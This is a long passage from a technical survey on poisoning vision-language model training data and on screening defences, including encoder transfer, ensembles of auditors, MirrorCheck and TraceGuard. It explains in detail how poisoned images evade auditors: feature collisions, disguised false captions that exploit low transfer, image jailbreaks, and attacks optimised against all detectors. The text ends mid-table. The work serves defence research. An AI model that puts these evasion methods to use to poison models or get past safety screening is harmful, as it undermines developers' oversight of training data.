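Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three experiments that people tend to confuse, and the distinction also applies to auditors. In the first, a researcher makes one set of altered images to fool auditor A and another to fool auditor B, then compares which false associations get through. This shows which associations are vulnerable but does not test both auditors on the same images. In the second, the researcher gives both auditors the same set of altered images, as the joint-miss formula requires. In the third, the researcher optimises the images against both auditors at once, as a well-informed attacker would. The result of one experiment does not bound the result of another. Images made to fool A may fail against B, making the pair look stronger than it would against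 images optimised to fool both.

In their own tests, how well each safeguard worked depended heavily on the attack. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt that ended in a machine-generated string of odd tokens, but none of the 100 attack prompts written in fluent sentences. The guard model held that fluent attack to a 3% success rate, but it let through 19% when another language model rewrote the prompts, even though that attack used one thirtieth of the search budget. Wherever the tests were precise enough to compare, attacks on the combined safeguards succeeded more often than the separate results had implied.

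Unlike a jailbreaker, an attacker who poisons training data needs altered images that pass both checks and still teach the target model something false. The adaptive attacks on TraceGuard showed that hiding the poison sometimes, but not always, weakens it. Finding out for a given pair of checks requires having an attacker with full knowledge of both make the poison, then screening it, training the target on whatever survives, and counting how often the finished model gives the attacker's answer.

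## Whether a different encoder fails on different images

A developer who gives the auditor and the target different vision encoders hopes the encoders will fail on different images. Some evidence supports this for unaltered photos, because DINOv2 can distinguish CLIP-blind pairs, which are pairs of images that CLIP confuses with each other.

For altered images, the answer depends on transfer, the extent to which an image altered to mislead one encoder also misleads another. Transfer does not matter for plain mislabelling, where the picture is unaltered, or for harmful pairs with unaltered pictures and true captions. An auditor that checks one pair at a time can detect a feature collision only if the alteration affects its own encoder. When an attacker has instead altered an image to get a false caption past the auditor, an alteration that affects the auditor's encoder prevents it from rejecting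 the caption.

### Why an alteration carries over

Two encoders are likely to react similarly to an alteration if they rely on similar details of pictures, and encoders trained on similar images with similar objectives probably do. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, found some evidence that the training data matters. They made universal perturbations, each a single faint pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. The patterns they made with CLIP encoders trained on remote-sensing images, such as satellite photos, looked like those images. Many of the patterns they made with ordinary CLIP encoders looked to people like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, although the encoders matched them to unrelated things such as cheese.

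*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation of why some attacks don't transfer. It compares two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently internally. Changing the input has the same effect on both networks' outputs, but changing the internal representation usually doesn't.

To see why, suppose the first network multiplies its input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, so its output is BAx. The second multiplies by QA and then by BQ⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix. The outputs are always equal, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. If an attacker adds δ to the input, both outputs change by BAδ. If the attacker adds δ between the two steps, the first output changes by Bδ and the second by BQ⁻¹δ, and these two changes can be very different.

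The paper classes image jailbreaks, images altered to make a model comply with harmful requests, among the attacks that do not transfer. This makes sense because the language model receives an image only as features converted by a connector, and each model's connector learns its own conversion. An image that changes one language model's input in a way that helps the attack may not do so for another.

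Feature collisions should be less fragile. Suppose a second encoder G gives the features of the first encoder F multiplied by a matrix Q. For a poisoned image x_p and the image x_o that it imitates,

‖G(x_p) − G(x_o)‖ ≤ ‖Q‖ · ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖

where ‖Q‖ is the most that Q can stretch any vector. If the two images have the same features in F, they also have the same features in G. The attacker has matched one image to another, and the match survives a change of coordinates. Real encoders differ by more than a matrix, so a collision can fail to transfer when the second encoder preserves a difference between the two images that the first one has lost. This argument is a derivation, not a published result.

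### Collisions made with another model

The most direct evidence on collisions comes from Shadowcast, in which Xu and colleagues made poisoned images with the encoders of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on them. The three models differ in their encoders, connectors and language model weights.

The attack was weaker overall than with LLaVA's own encoder, but it generally still worked. Adding more poison raised the success rate on all four tasks with both source models, except on the junk-food task with MiniGPT-v2. The comparison between the two source models is not entirely fair, because Xu and colleagues applied random resizing and cropping when they made the InstructBLIP images, to match how InstructBLIP is trained, but not when they made the MiniGPT-v2 images.

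So a collision in one encoder can carry over to another strongly enough to poison a model, yet may still be too weak for an auditor to detect. Training adds up small shifts across dozens of pairs, but an auditor that judges one pair at a time sees only one small shift at a time. A weakly transferred collision might teach LLaVA-1.5 to call Trump "Biden" even if an auditor never names Trump when shown an altered photo of Biden.

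Xu and colleagues also measured transfer only from the other encoders to LLaVA's. An InstructBLIP auditor that protects LLaVA-1.5 would need transfer from LLaVA's encoder to its own. In Li and colleagues' tests, VDC, which probably used InstructBLIP, missed most of the Shadowcast poison. Either little of the collision transferred to its encoder or its questions didn't reveal the contradiction.

An attacker may not know which encoder the target has. If the attacker guesses InstructBLIP's and the target is LLaVA-1.5, the collision works fully on an auditor with InstructBLIP's encoder but more weakly on the target. The best auditor for catching collisions therefore has the encoder the attacker used, which is the target's own only if the attacker knew it or guessed correctly. Xu and colleagues think an attacker could realistically know the encoder of many systems, because so many use open models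 and encoders.

### Confusing an encoder and controlling an answer

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates two conditions that an altered image must meet to mislead a model with an unknown encoder. The alteration must change the encoder's output, and that change must then pass through the connector and the language model and alter the answer. Published attacks meet the first condition fairly easily.

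Huang and colleagues added one universal pattern, with no colour value changed by more than 12/255, to every picture in eight image-classification collections. They tested nine encoders that had played no part in making the pattern, including OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a SigLIP encoder and several much larger models. Their measure was the share of the clean score that an encoder lost:

(s_clean − s_altered) / s_clean

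A pattern made with a single encoder lowered the scores of the nine by an average of 48.4%. Patterns made with pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders lowered them by 69.2%, 73.6% and 75.6%. An attacker who can download more encoders therefore has a better chance against an encoder they have never tried.

The pattern from the pool of 64 did less damage to most of the complete vision-language models.

| Model | Loss of caption score on COCO | Loss of accuracy on OK-VQA questions |
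|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 64.1% | 53.7% |

Captioning, question answering and classification use different scores, so the comparison with the encoders is rough. But it fits the idea that some of the damage to the features doesn't affect the answer.

Newer models are also easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues altered photos using only CLIP's ViT-L/14, asked other models to caption them, and had a judge model check the captions. The attack succeeded on 55.4% of the photos with LLaVA. It also succeeded on 41.2% with InternVL3 and 39.0% with Qwen2.5-VL, although both have their own encoders. A stronger version, which used three CLIP encoders and varied the input while making the images, succeeded on 66.8% of the photos with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 80.0% with GPT-4o and 81.7% with GPT-5.4. The average permitted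 change was 8/255, but some pixels could change by more because the attack concentrated its changes on the regions mentioned in a description of the photo.

The rates above all come from attacks without a chosen description, where any sufficiently wrong answer counted as a success. To get a false caption past an auditor, the attacker needs the auditor to give one particular wrong answer. Huang and colleagues also made patterns that push models towards a chosen description, so specific errors can transfer too.

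Confusion would be enough to expose a clean-label collision. If the auditor describes the altered photo of Biden as anybody else, it will find that the caption does not match. But a developer whose auditor has a different encoder may not see such high rates of confusion with collisions, because the researchers who obtained those rates designed their images to mislead as many models as possible. An attacker who makes collisions wants to change the target encoder's features without affecting any other encoder. Shadowcast's images largely left the CLIP-score filter and VDC unaffected, although they weren't designed to.

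The strongest evidence against transfer comes from attacks that try to control a model's whole answer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 open models. For each of 30 models, they optimised an image until the model gave useful answers to harmful requests. The image always worked on the model it was optimised against and never on any other, even one that shared its vision encoder or language model. They then optimised images against three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it.

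Most of the models came from the Prismatic family, whose training recipe updates the connector and the language model but not the encoder. Two of these models with the same encoder therefore got the same features from the jailbreak image, yet one complied and the other did not, so the difference must have arisen after the encoder. This is evidence that different connectors and language models respond differently to unusual features, but it is little evidence about whether different encoders produce different features.

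Attack images transferred only to near-copies of the model they were made for. Schaeffer and colleagues built four models from the same ViT-L/14, the same language model and the same initial connector, and gave three of them extra training data. An image made for the model without extra data raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was made for. Training for three passes through the same data instead of one also weakened the attack, giving a score of about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. Optimising an image against eight near-copies brought transfer close to the maximum for most targets. But it never worked on a model whose developers had trained the connector on its own first, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the connector plays a critical part.

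They don't claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. They also suggest that an image has so many adjustable pixel values that the optimiser easily finds a solution specific to the models under attack.

This result matters for screening when an attacker wants an image that makes the auditor answer "yes" to every question. The attacker may need a near-copy of the auditor to make such an image, so a developer could get some protection by training a private connector while keeping the same encoder. A private connector would not protect against a feature collision, which doesn't require control over the auditor's answer.

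### Why kinship is a poor guide

Evidence is mixed on whether encoders from the same family are more likely to fail on the same images, so a developer who wants an encoder that fails on different images may not get one by choosing a different family.

Zhang and colleagues compared which parts of a photo matter most to different encoders. They took the most important 20% of patches for each encoder and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was 0.156 for SigLIP and CLIP's ViT-L/14, and 0.095 for SigLIP and a smaller CLIP encoder. Two random choices of 20% would score about 0.11, since they would share 4% of the patches and cover 36% between them. The overlap between these encoders was therefore close to what chance would produce.

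This seems to favour changing the encoder, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such differences weaken transfer. But they also compared ViT-L/14 with LLaVA-1.5, which contains a ViT-L/14 encoder, and got 0.112, again about chance. The language model evidently attends to different patches from its own encoder. Yet images altered with ViT-L/14 misled LLaVA more often than they misled InternVL3 or Qwen2.5-VL, so two systems can attend to different parts of a photo and still fail on the same altered photo.

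A closely related encoder can also resist alterations that mislead the original. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard ViT-L/14 with TeCoA and FARE, two versions trained on altered images to make them harder to mislead. The researchers altered photos by up to 8/255 to push one encoder's patch features away from their original values, then had LLaVA-1.5 caption the photos with each of the three encoders. The table gives the caption scores, where higher is better.

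| Encoder used to alter the photos | LLaVA-1.5 with standard CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 with TeCoA | LLaVA-1.5 with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean photos) | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| Standard CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

Photos altered against standard CLIP ruined the captions of the model with standard CLIP but had almost no effect on the models with TeCoA and FARE. The apparent improvement with TeCoA probably comes from sampling, since the clean scores cover the whole collection and the scores on altered photos cover only 500. Photos altered against FARE cut the score of the model with standard CLIP by two thirds.

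To explain the asymmetry, Mei and colleagues tracked how far the features moved during each attack. Small, superficial changes can mislead the standard encoder but barely affect a robust one. Misleading a robust encoder takes changes that shift its features a long way, and these changes also disrupt the standard encoder.

The same photos affected models with other encoders to different degrees. With a permitted change of 16/255, photos altered against standard CLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 55.2 but Qwen-VL's only from 138.5 to 131.2. Photos altered against FARE lowered MiniGPT-4's score to 8.9 and Qwen-VL's to 101.4. Huang and colleagues found that alterations made with older convolutional encoders transferred poorly to Vision Transformers such as ViT-L/14, while alterations made with Vision Transformers could transfer to the convolutional encoders.

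The direction of transfer matters when choosing an auditor. If the target uses the standard ViT-L/14 and the auditor uses FARE, the auditor would be hard to mislead, which helps against disguised false captions. But it would probably also be unaffected by collisions made against the target, so it would match the altered Biden photo to Biden's name and pass it.

The opposite arrangement, where the target has FARE and the auditor has standard CLIP, looks better for catching collisions. An attacker would have to make a collision strong enough to mislead FARE, which is likely to disturb the auditor's features as well. However, the target would be weaker, since LLaVA-1.5 scored 102.4 on clean photos with FARE and 115.5 with standard CLIP. Mei and colleagues tested alterations that weren't aimed at a particular result, so it is unknown whether the asymmetry holds for collisions.

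### TraceGuard with other encoders

TraceGuard, a poison filter that compares each pair with its neighbours in the collection, normally uses OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. Li and colleagues replaced this encoder with four others and ran the filter again on all 19 attacks. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 has the same design as the default but comes from an open reproduction of CLIP. The table gives recall first and the share of clean pairs removed second.

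| Encoder in the filter | Shadowcast | MP-Nav | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% / 7.39% | 100% / 4.45% | 100% / 4.72% |
| CLIP RN50 | 2% / 5.09% | 0% / 5.03% | 100% / 4.72% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% / 11.28% | 0% / 11.28% | 1% / 5.01% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% / 49.90% | 100% / 53.30% | 61.67% / 4.83% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% / 7.39% | 0% / 9.65% | 10.33% / 10.00% |

Only the default encoder in the table is best at everything. SigLIP found all of the Shadowcast poison but none of the MP-Nav poison. RN50 missed nearly all of the Shadowcast poison but caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison. OpenCLIP caught every poisoned pair in two of the attacks, but only by discarding about half of the clean data. Averaged over all 19 attacks, recall was 98% with the default encoder, 72% with ViT-B/16, 67% with RN50, 63% with OpenCLIP and 28% with SigLIP.

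TraceGuard forms several candidate groups of suspicious pairs and removes the group that stands out most in its rankings. A new encoder changes the rankings, which can change which group the filter removes and how many pairs that group contains. A small difference in the features could therefore switch the filter from removing a group with all of the poison to removing one with none. For this reason, a difference in results between encoders does not establish that some encoders register a given poison and others do not.

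The rule can have this effect even when the features stay the same. On MP-Nav with the default encoder, TraceGuard first selected a group containing only 5% of the poison and 20.1% of the clean pairs. After the later steps, it removed 100% of the poison and 4.4% of the clean pairs.

The result for Targeted Poisoning, a plain mislabelling attack, is another sign of the problem. A CLIP-score threshold caught all of this poison, as did TraceGuard with its default encoder, but TraceGuard with SigLIP caught none. SigLIP was trained to match pictures with texts, so it is unlikely to miss captions that are plainly wrong. More likely, the rule picked the wrong group. Li and colleagues kept the filter's settings fixed when they changed encoders, and those settings may suit ViT-B/32 better than SigLIP.

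They also replaced the text encoder whenever they replaced the image encoder, so the text features could account for some of the differences. A cleaner test would change only the image encoder, remove the same share of pairs every time, and compare how highly each encoder ranks the poison.

The experiment does not show whether sharing the target's encoder helps, either. The Shadowcast target was probably LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder, ViT-L/14, is not among the four replacements. RN50, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 also come from OpenAI, but the filter caught 2% of the poison with the first, 3% with the second and all of it with the third. These results give no reason to expect that an encoder more closely related to the target's would filter better or worse.

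They do show that a recall figure for this kind of filter applies only to the encoder used in the test, so a developer who switches encoders has to measure recall again for each kind of poison.

### Two ways to exploit low transfer

Suppose the auditor and a frozen target have different encoders, and an attacker wants the target to identify Trump as Biden. Each poisoned image needs a caption that matches the auditor's features for that image but contradicts the target's. Low transfer between the encoders gives the attacker two ways to do this.

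A poisoned image can get past an auditor with a different encoder when the alteration doesn't transfer to that encoder. In a Shadowcast collision, for example, the auditor still recognises an altered photo of Biden as Biden. Low transfer also let most of the Nightshade poison past the alignment filter in that paper. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the auditor for this to happen.

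The other is the reverse case, a photo of Trump captioned "Joe Biden" and altered so that the auditor's encoder gives it Biden's features. If the alteration doesn't transfer to the target, the target learns the false name. This attack achieves little when the two models share an encoder, so giving the auditor its own encoder creates a new vulnerability.

The second method requires the attacker to know or guess the auditor's encoder, so a developer can make this attack harder by keeping the encoder secret. Secrecy helps less if the auditor uses one of the few encoders that most developers use. A person can still see that the disguised pair's caption is wrong, so human spot checks could catch it.

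Low transfer helps the developer when the attacker has targeted the wrong encoder. If the attacker disguises the Trump photo for a CLIP auditor and the developer uses SigLIP, the auditor may still flag the false name. Likewise, an auditor whose encoder is unaffected by the alteration could reject the false caption on a partly altered check-engine photo.

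## Combining several encoders

An image altered to fool one encoder often does not fool another, so no single auditor catches every altered image, and a developer may want to run several. The target's frozen encoder can expose a feature collision, and an unaffected encoder can expose the reverse case, a disguised photo with a false caption. Running both auditors could therefore catch both, depending on how the developer combines their verdicts.

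The developer can remove a pair if any auditor flags it, or only if most of them do. If the auditors give scores, the developer can average them and remove the pairs with the worst averages. The developer can also remove the pairs on which an auditor with the target's encoder disagrees with an auditor that has an unrelated encoder.

### What each rule catches

The any-flag rule discards a lot of clean data. If five auditors each flag 5% of the clean pairs, and their mistakes are independent, the rule removes 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, of the clean data. That is about 790 pairs from a set of 3,500. A majority vote among the same auditors removes only about 0.1%.

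For a fair comparison, the thresholds should be set so that every rule removes 5% of the clean pairs. The recall figures in the table below are calculated, not measured. They assume five auditors, one of which has the target's encoder, and an alteration that affects only that one. Each auditor gives every pair a suspicion score, and the scores of clean pairs are normally distributed. A mismatch between features and text raises an auditor's score by 2.93 standard deviations, enough for one auditor to catch 90% of such pairs on its own. If an auditor's features match the text, it scores the pair as if it were clean.

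| Rule | Feature collision | Reverse case | Plain mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor with the target's encoder, alone | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Either of two auditors flags the pair | 84% | 84% | 97% |
| Any of five flags it | 74% | 99% | Over 99% |
| At least three of five flag it | 16% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Average of five scores | 37% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Two auditors disagree | 82% | 82% | 27% |

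In the rows with two auditors, one has the target's encoder and the other has an unaffected one.

The majority vote does badly on collisions because four auditors outvote the only one that receives the mismatch. If four of the five shared the target's encoder instead, the vote would catch most collisions and miss most reverse cases. Adding auditors from more encoder families therefore makes a majority vote worse at catching collisions.

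Averaging has a similar problem. Suppose k of n auditors receive the mismatch, and it raises each of their scores by d standard deviations. The average score rises by kd/n, while averaging n independent scores shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√n of its former size. The poisoned pair therefore stands out by

(kd/n) / (1/√n) = kd/√n

standard deviations. With five auditors and d = 2.93, that is 6.5 if all of them receive the mismatch but only 1.3 if one does. Averaging improves on a single well-placed auditor only when k is greater than √n, which for five auditors means at least three. If the auditors' errors on clean pairs are correlated, averaging removes less of the noise and the result is worse.

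Li and colleagues do not simply average TraceGuard's six measures, because an average could hide a large difference in one of them. They convert each measure to a percentile, and several of TraceGuard's rankings use the largest of two or more percentiles, so one extreme value is enough to put a pair near the top. Percentiles would also help when combining encoders, whose raw similarity scores are often on different scales.

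Under the any-flag rule, a flag from one auditor is enough, but each extra auditor requires a stricter threshold for all of them. Going from two auditors to five raises recall on the reverse case from 84% to 99% but lowers it on collisions from 84% to 74%. The reverse case poses little risk to a developer who will keep the target's encoder frozen, so on these assumptions the auditor with the target's encoder is best used alone against collisions. Adding one unaffected auditor makes sense if other people will train on the data or if the encoder will change during training.

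### Disagreement as a signal

The disagreement rule misses most plain mislabelling because both auditors agree in rejecting the pair. The developer could also remove pairs that both reject, but that would be the any-flag rule. For yes-or-no verdicts on a caption, disagreement therefore catches nothing that the any-flag rule would miss.

Using two auditors with different encoders can catch more when they describe the image without using the supplied text. In the strawberry attack on reward models, both auditors would find the fruit that the prompt asked for and pass the picture. But if the developer asked which fruits the picture showed, the auditor with the attacked encoder should list strawberries and the other should not. The disagreement would expose the altered picture even though its text was correct.

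A developer can also compare encoders without a language model, by using each one to find the ten images in the collection most similar to a given image. For an altered photo of Biden, the attacked encoder should return mostly photos of Trump, while an unaffected encoder should return mostly photos of Biden.

Encoders also disagree about ordinary photos, such as the CLIP-blind pairs, so a disagreement rule would flag some clean images. The developer would need to measure how often this happens before choosing a threshold.

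*Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) compared how strongly five encoders react to the same alterations by measuring the change in their patch features on 15 pairs of clean and altered images. DINOv2's features changed the most, by an average cosine distance of 0.13 to 0.18 per image. Those of CLIP ViT-B/32 changed by only about 0.05, which the paper attributes to its coarse grid of 7 by 7 patches, compared with 37 by 37 for DINOv2. The sample is small, and distances may not be comparable between encoders. The measurement also requires the clean original, which an auditor doesn't have.

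### MirrorCheck

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a detector that looks for this kind of disagreement and averages the results from several encoders. It protects a finished model from altered images that users submit.

The protected model captions the image, and a text-to-image generator draws a new image from the caption. Several image encoders then convert both images into vectors. Suppose an attacker has altered a photo of a bus so that the model captions it as a cat. The generator draws a cat, and an encoder that the alteration doesn't affect produces dissimilar vectors for the cat and the bus.

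For an input image x, a generated image x′ and n encoders I₁ to Iₙ, the score is the average cosine similarity:

S = (1/n) · Σ cos(Iₖ(x), Iₖ(x′))

MirrorCheck flags the image if S is below a threshold. Fares and colleagues use several encoders because the attacker may have used one of them to build the attack. The full version also picks the generator and the encoders at random for each image and adds a little random noise to the encoders' weights, so an attacker can't know exactly which networks the image has to mislead.

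Each test of the detector used 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered images. The table gives the share that the detector classified correctly at the smallest noise setting.

| Protected model | Attack | One CLIP encoder | Ten CLIP encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM-T | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| BLIP-2 | Attack-Bard | 88.3% | 92.7% |
| LLaVA | Attack-MMFM | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| OpenFlamingo | Attack-MMFM | 80.0% | 79.7% |
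| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM-T | 64.2% | 65.5% |

Ten encoders were slightly better than one in most cases, and Fares and colleagues report that the benefit levels off after five to seven. All the encoders in this test were CLIP models, so a more varied set might have helped more.

A simpler version averages the similarity scores from five fixed CLIP encoders, and this average can still fall when an attack misleads one of them. On the AttackVLM-T images for UniDiffuser, the alteration lowered the mean score by 0.19 to 0.31 in four of the encoders but raised it from 0.750 to 0.807 in ViT-B/32. The attack was presumably built on ViT-B/32, so that the altered image had the features of the attacker's chosen subject. The generated image also showed that subject, so the two images matched in that encoder.

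ViT-B/32 alone classified only 36.6% of the images correctly, which is worse than chance. The other four encoders were each between 87.4% and 91.6% accurate. Combining all five by averaging gave 87.0% accuracy, slightly below the worst of those four. It is not obvious why ViT-B/32 was 89.5% accurate when Fares and colleagues used a different generator, ControlNet.

The average still worked fairly well in that test because the evidence was present in four encoders' outputs and only one encoder was fooled. When auditors compare a feature collision with its supplied caption, the mismatch may instead appear only in the output of the target's encoder.

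The paper also tested a simple form of the disagreement rule. Five vision-language models, including the protected one, responded to the same image, and the detector flagged the image if their responses differed. This detector scored between 0.57 and 0.70 in twelve tests, compared with 0.66 to 0.99 for the two versions of MirrorCheck. Models often describe an ordinary photo in different ways, which may explain the low scores. Asking a specific question, such as who is in the photo, would probably work better.

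### When the attacker knows the encoders

Fares and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how MirrorCheck worked. Such an attacker alters the image so that the protected model gives the wrong caption and the image generated from that caption still looks similar to the altered image in every encoder the attacker knows. The attacker substitutes other encoders for any they don't know.

The table shows detection accuracy for the version that adds no noise to the encoders.

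| Encoders in MirrorCheck | Attacker knows all | Knows all but one | Knows all but two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 90% | – |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 4 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 85% |

When the attacker knew none of the encoders, MirrorCheck was 90% accurate with either one encoder or two. When the attacker knew all of them, accuracy rose from 55% with one encoder to 75% with five, or from 50% to 85% when MirrorCheck added noise. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests the test used about 20 images, so small differences mean little.

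In another test, the attacker had full access to the detector and a pool of ten encoders, but didn't know which ones MirrorCheck would pick. Accuracy was about 95% with three encoders at the two lower noise settings, and over 98% with seven or more at every setting. This test used only ten pairs of images and targets, too few to establish such a high rate. Adapting the attacks to avoid detection also made the model's captions less similar to the ones the attacker wanted.

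### Using MirrorCheck to screen a dataset

These tests covered images sent to a finished model, not training data. During screening the target model doesn't exist yet, so a developer would have to caption the images with a clean model that has the same encoder, such as an unmodified LLaVA-1.5.

For a Shadowcast photo of Biden, that model might write "Donald Trump", and the generator would draw Trump. Encoders that the alteration doesn't affect could flag the difference between the photo of Biden and the picture of Trump. The developer should leave the target's own encoder out of this comparison, because it gives the altered photo Trump's features, which would raise the similarity score. This procedure could also catch the reverse case, but it would pass plain mislabelled pairs, because it never uses the text supplied with the image.

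Alternatively, the developer could generate the new image from the supplied text. Every encoder could then detect plain mislabelling. But for the altered photo of Biden, the generator would draw Biden, and only the target's encoder would find a mismatch. The comparison would therefore have to include that encoder, and averaging its score with several others could hide the mismatch.

Both approaches need a generator that can draw the relevant difference. Pictures of older men in dark suits may look similar to an encoder regardless of who the men are, and a generator may not draw a recognisable check-engine light. Neither approach helps against unaltered pictures with true but harmful text, such as the bicycle photos that promote a brand of tyre.

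Poison is also much rarer in training data than altered images were in these tests, where they made up half of the total. On UniDiffuser, the average of five encoders caught 87% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. At those rates, screening 30,000 pairs, 300 of them poisoned, would remove 261 poisoned pairs and about 3,860 clean ones.

The full procedure takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, or roughly 174 days for a million images. Reducing the generator's steps from 50 to 10 cuts this to 1.2 seconds per image, or about two weeks for the million. Fares and colleagues describe the resulting loss of detection performance as small.

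### Asking one encoder more questions

A developer can get more information out of one encoder instead of adding others. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use a single frozen CLIP-style model to score each image's similarity to 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants.

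An alteration made to change one answer may also disturb the others. A picture that scores high for one vehicle prompt, for example, should usually score high for closely related prompts too. The detector summarises the scores in 43 numbers, which describe the response in each category, how much related prompts differ, how far the scores are from those of clean images, and how much they change when the software slightly shifts or blurs the image or changes its contrast. A small neural network trained on clean and altered images then classifies the image from these numbers.

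*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses a simpler form of the idea, comparing the image with a small set of captions chosen to detect alterations.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector on images altered to mislead the CLIP-style model that the detector itself used. The detector's AUC (50% is chance) was 91% to 99.95% when it was trained on the same kind of attack, and 90% to 99.8% when it was trained on a different kind. The detector could therefore identify altered images despite the shared encoder.

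Attacks that took the detector into account were more successful. The detector's mean AUC against three such attacks was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another standard set of small images. The best of four detectors based on distances between features scored 69.3% and 75.2%, so the prompts added information. An AUC of about 80% would still mean many false positives and false negatives. The detector takes about 30 milliseconds per image, or roughly eight hours for a million images on one graphics card.

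A feature collision would be a harder test than any of these attacks, which pushed images towards wrong labels without copying the features of a real photo. If an altered photo of Biden has exactly the same whole-image vector as an ordinary photo of Trump, it also has the same similarity to all 70 prompts. Of the 43 numbers, 41 depend only on the image's original vector, so they would be identical for the two photos. Only the two that measure the effect of slight changes to the image could differ. This is an inference from the detector's design, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test collisions.

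Those two numbers could still be useful, because a collision may disappear when the image shifts by a few pixels. In the published tests, this group of measures improved detection more than any other. But an attacker can build a collision to withstand such changes, as Xu and colleagues did for Shadowcast. When the caption contradicts the features, it seems more promising to ask about the caption, using an auditor that shares the target's encoder.

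### Attackers who optimise against every auditor

Researchers have long doubted that several weak defences add up to a strong one. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) used the any-flag rule to combine three detectors of altered images. The attacker knew all three and treated them as one detector whose output was the highest of their scores. With no detectors in place, misleading the image classifier took an average distortion of 0.11 (the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images). Evading all three detectors as well took 0.18, which people still couldn't see.

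Part of the reason was that images made to evade one detector often evaded the others. Images made to evade Gong and colleagues' detector also evaded Feinman and colleagues' detector 96% of the time, but the reverse happened only 21% of the time.

He and colleagues also attacked two defences whose designers had chosen the parts to complement each other. One compared a classifier's outputs on the original image, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours. On CIFAR-10, evading the whole system took less distortion than misleading the classifier on the reduced-colour copy alone. The other combined a general classifier with several specialists, and evading it took 81% more distortion than evading a single classifier. Both attacks succeeded on every image tested.

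Newer tests have combined encoders inside one vision-language model. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA a large encoder trained to resist altered images, then added a second encoder with its own connector. The attacker knew the whole model and could change each colour value by up to 4/255. The table gives caption scores on COCO; higher scores are better.

| Encoders in LLaVA | Clean images | Altered images |
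|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 |
| Robust encoder | 110.4 | 93.2 |
| Robust encoder and standard CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 |
| Robust encoder and FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 |
| Two robust encoders | 108.9 | 94.4 |

Adding standard CLIP improved captions for clean images but removed most of the model's resistance to altered ones. Malik and colleagues conclude that a model with several encoders tends to be only as robust as its weakest one. A later paper, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), reports the same pattern under a stronger attack. The robust encoder scored 76.6 alone and 38.1 with FARE added, close to the 35.1 that FARE scored alone.

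When two encoders are in one auditor, both feed the same language model, so an attacker can change the answer by misleading either of them. Under the any-flag rule, separate auditors each have a veto, so the attacker has to mislead all of them, and adding a weak auditor doesn't make the others easier to evade. The result is therefore more a warning about combining encoders within one auditor than about using several auditors. It matters most for false captions on disguised images, since an easily misled encoder may even help against collisions.

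The objection from 2017 applies more directly to the any-flag rule, but the attackers in He and colleagues' work only had to cause a wrong answer and avoid detection. Here, an attacker who hides a collision from an auditor that uses the target's frozen encoder also weakens the poison. The attacker can often evade the other auditors without changing what the target learns.

A combination of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 auditors would therefore need its own test against an attacker who knows all three. The test would have to end by training the target model on the data that passes each screening rule. The attacks on MirrorCheck and the response-profile detector did not include this training step, so they measure how often altered images escape detection but not how much harm those images would do as training data.

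## Checks that do not pass the image through a neural network

An attacker who can download every encoder in an ensemble can try to alter an image until it misleads all of them. File hashes and counts of repeated phrases don't use a vision encoder, so the same alteration doesn't mislead these checks. They are therefore good candidates for independent evidence.

An independent check is useful only if the poison can change its result. A phrase count, for example, doesn't use the image, so it can't detect even an obvious mismatch between image and caption. The table lists what four independent checks measure and which kinds of poison can change their results.

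| Check | What it measures | Plain mislabelling | Feature collision | Harmful pair with a true caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Whether a file has changed since somebody catalogued it | Only if the file changed later | Only if the file changed later | Only if the file changed later |
| Phrase count | How often the same words recur | If the poison repeats a phrase often enough | If the poison repeats a phrase often enough | If the poison repeats a phrase often enough |
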